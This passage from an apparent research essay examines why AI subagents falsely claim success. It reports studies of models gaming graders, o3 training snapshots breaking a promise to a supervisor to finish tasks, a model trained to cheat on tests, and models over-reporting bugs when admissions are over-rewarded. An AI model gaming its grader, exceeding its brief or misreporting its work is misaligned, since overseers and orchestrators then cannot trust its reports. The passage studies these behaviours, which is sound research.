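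*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports this happening during training. A judge model scored answers against a list of criteria, and the model in training increasingly asserted that its answers met them, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers told a model to regrade suspicious answers, give no credit for such assertions, and quote the passage that satisfied each criterion. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The experiment involved no subagents, but it shows quite directly how training can produce false success when a grader accepts claims in place of the work.

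In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3.

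| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the late snapshot followed the grader's supposed preference over that of the company's leadership. The early snapshot was much less sensitive to the grader's supposed preference. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot already broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, which suggests that it acted by default as though completion earned the reward.

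These snapshots come from a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Each model also worked alone. Still, a promise to a supervisor is fairly close to a limit in a subagent's brief, and a subagent that breaks that limit to finish its task fails its orchestrator in much the same way.

For the reply to succeed, the habit also has to carry over to settings without a grader, and some evidence suggests that it can. Højmark and colleagues studied a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On test cases it hadn't trained on, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also cite MacDiarmid and others (2025), who found that training a model on open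 reward hacking increased its misbehaviour on prompts unlike the training tasks. However, Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of behaviour to appear mostly in tasks that resemble training. A delegated coding task resembles training more closely than an ordinary conversation does, because the subagent receives written instructions, works with tools and ends with a message that something else will judge.

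OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure. If this reduces false claims, it shows that rewards can change the behaviour, but the behaviour might have started for a reason other than rewards.

Rewarding admissions of failure too heavily can also make a model report faults that don't exist. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that had to judge whether programs were correct and could bluff by approving a buggy one. Raising the reward for honestly calling a buggy program buggy, relative to the reward for a bluff, made honesty more attractive. Past a certain ratio, the models also started to call correct programs buggy. That ratio was only slightly above the one needed for honesty to rise from the start. When the expected reward for honesty was twice that for a bluff, one model's approval of correct programs fell to 65% partway through training before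 recovering. A subagent trained too hard to admit failure could likewise report good work as broken, and its orchestrator would waste effort on unnecessary repairs.

The comparison partly holds, since general training does seem able to teach a model to satisfy a grader at the expense of the task. But the orchestrator that depends on a subagent isn't the grader the subagent was trained against. A manager in hierarchical reinforcement learning can correct a worker by changing its reward, whereas an orchestrator can change the brief, run more checks or choose another subagent, none of which removes that habit from the original subagent.

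### Other explanations for the same failures

A subagent may lack the skill for its task. This probably explains many incomplete programs and some false claims, such as those of the small models in the browser test that seemed not to notice they had failed. But lack of skill explains a false report only when the agent couldn't have known the report was false, so it explains OverclaimBench less well. Smyth and colleagues checked in advance that a model could find every planted defect when it reviewed the relevant files in isolation. Reading hundreds of files without losing track may be a separate skill, but an agent that lacks it can still say which files it didn't open.

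Alternatively, the model may have learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A coding agent might similarly learn that its goal is to pass the tests, if passing them always coincided with the intended goal in training. Such an agent would behave the same way whatever it believed about the grader, so a fixed wrong goal is hard to reconcile with the late o3 snapshot's change from 87% to 9%.

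The line between the two isn't sharp, because pursuing the grader's approval is also a goal that nobody intended. But the difference affects which remedy works. Developers can correct an agent that confuses tests with the task by training it on examples where passing the tests isn't the same as doing the task. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail with an agent that pursues approval, since it can also do well on the new examples by working out what their grader rewards.

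Models may also imitate the reports that people write. Programmers mostly announce work when they believe it is finished, so training text probably contains many more messages like "Done, all tests pass" than admissions that half the files remain unread. If imitation were the only cause, false claims should be common before reinforcement learning and shouldn't increase during it, but they did increase in *OPD Before RL*. However, that model had first learned from example answers, so imitation may have supplied the phrases and the rewards may have made them more frequent.

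Several of these causes could affect the same subagent. To separate them, researchers could train copies of one model on the same briefs, reward one group according to its reports and another according to the actual state of the work, and count how often each group falsely reports success. Wu and colleagues come closest to this experiment, because their comparison on BrowseComp changes how subagents earn credit. But both of their versions base the team's reward on the final answer, and their main result is the accuracy of that answer, which can improve even if the subagents' reports are no more honest.
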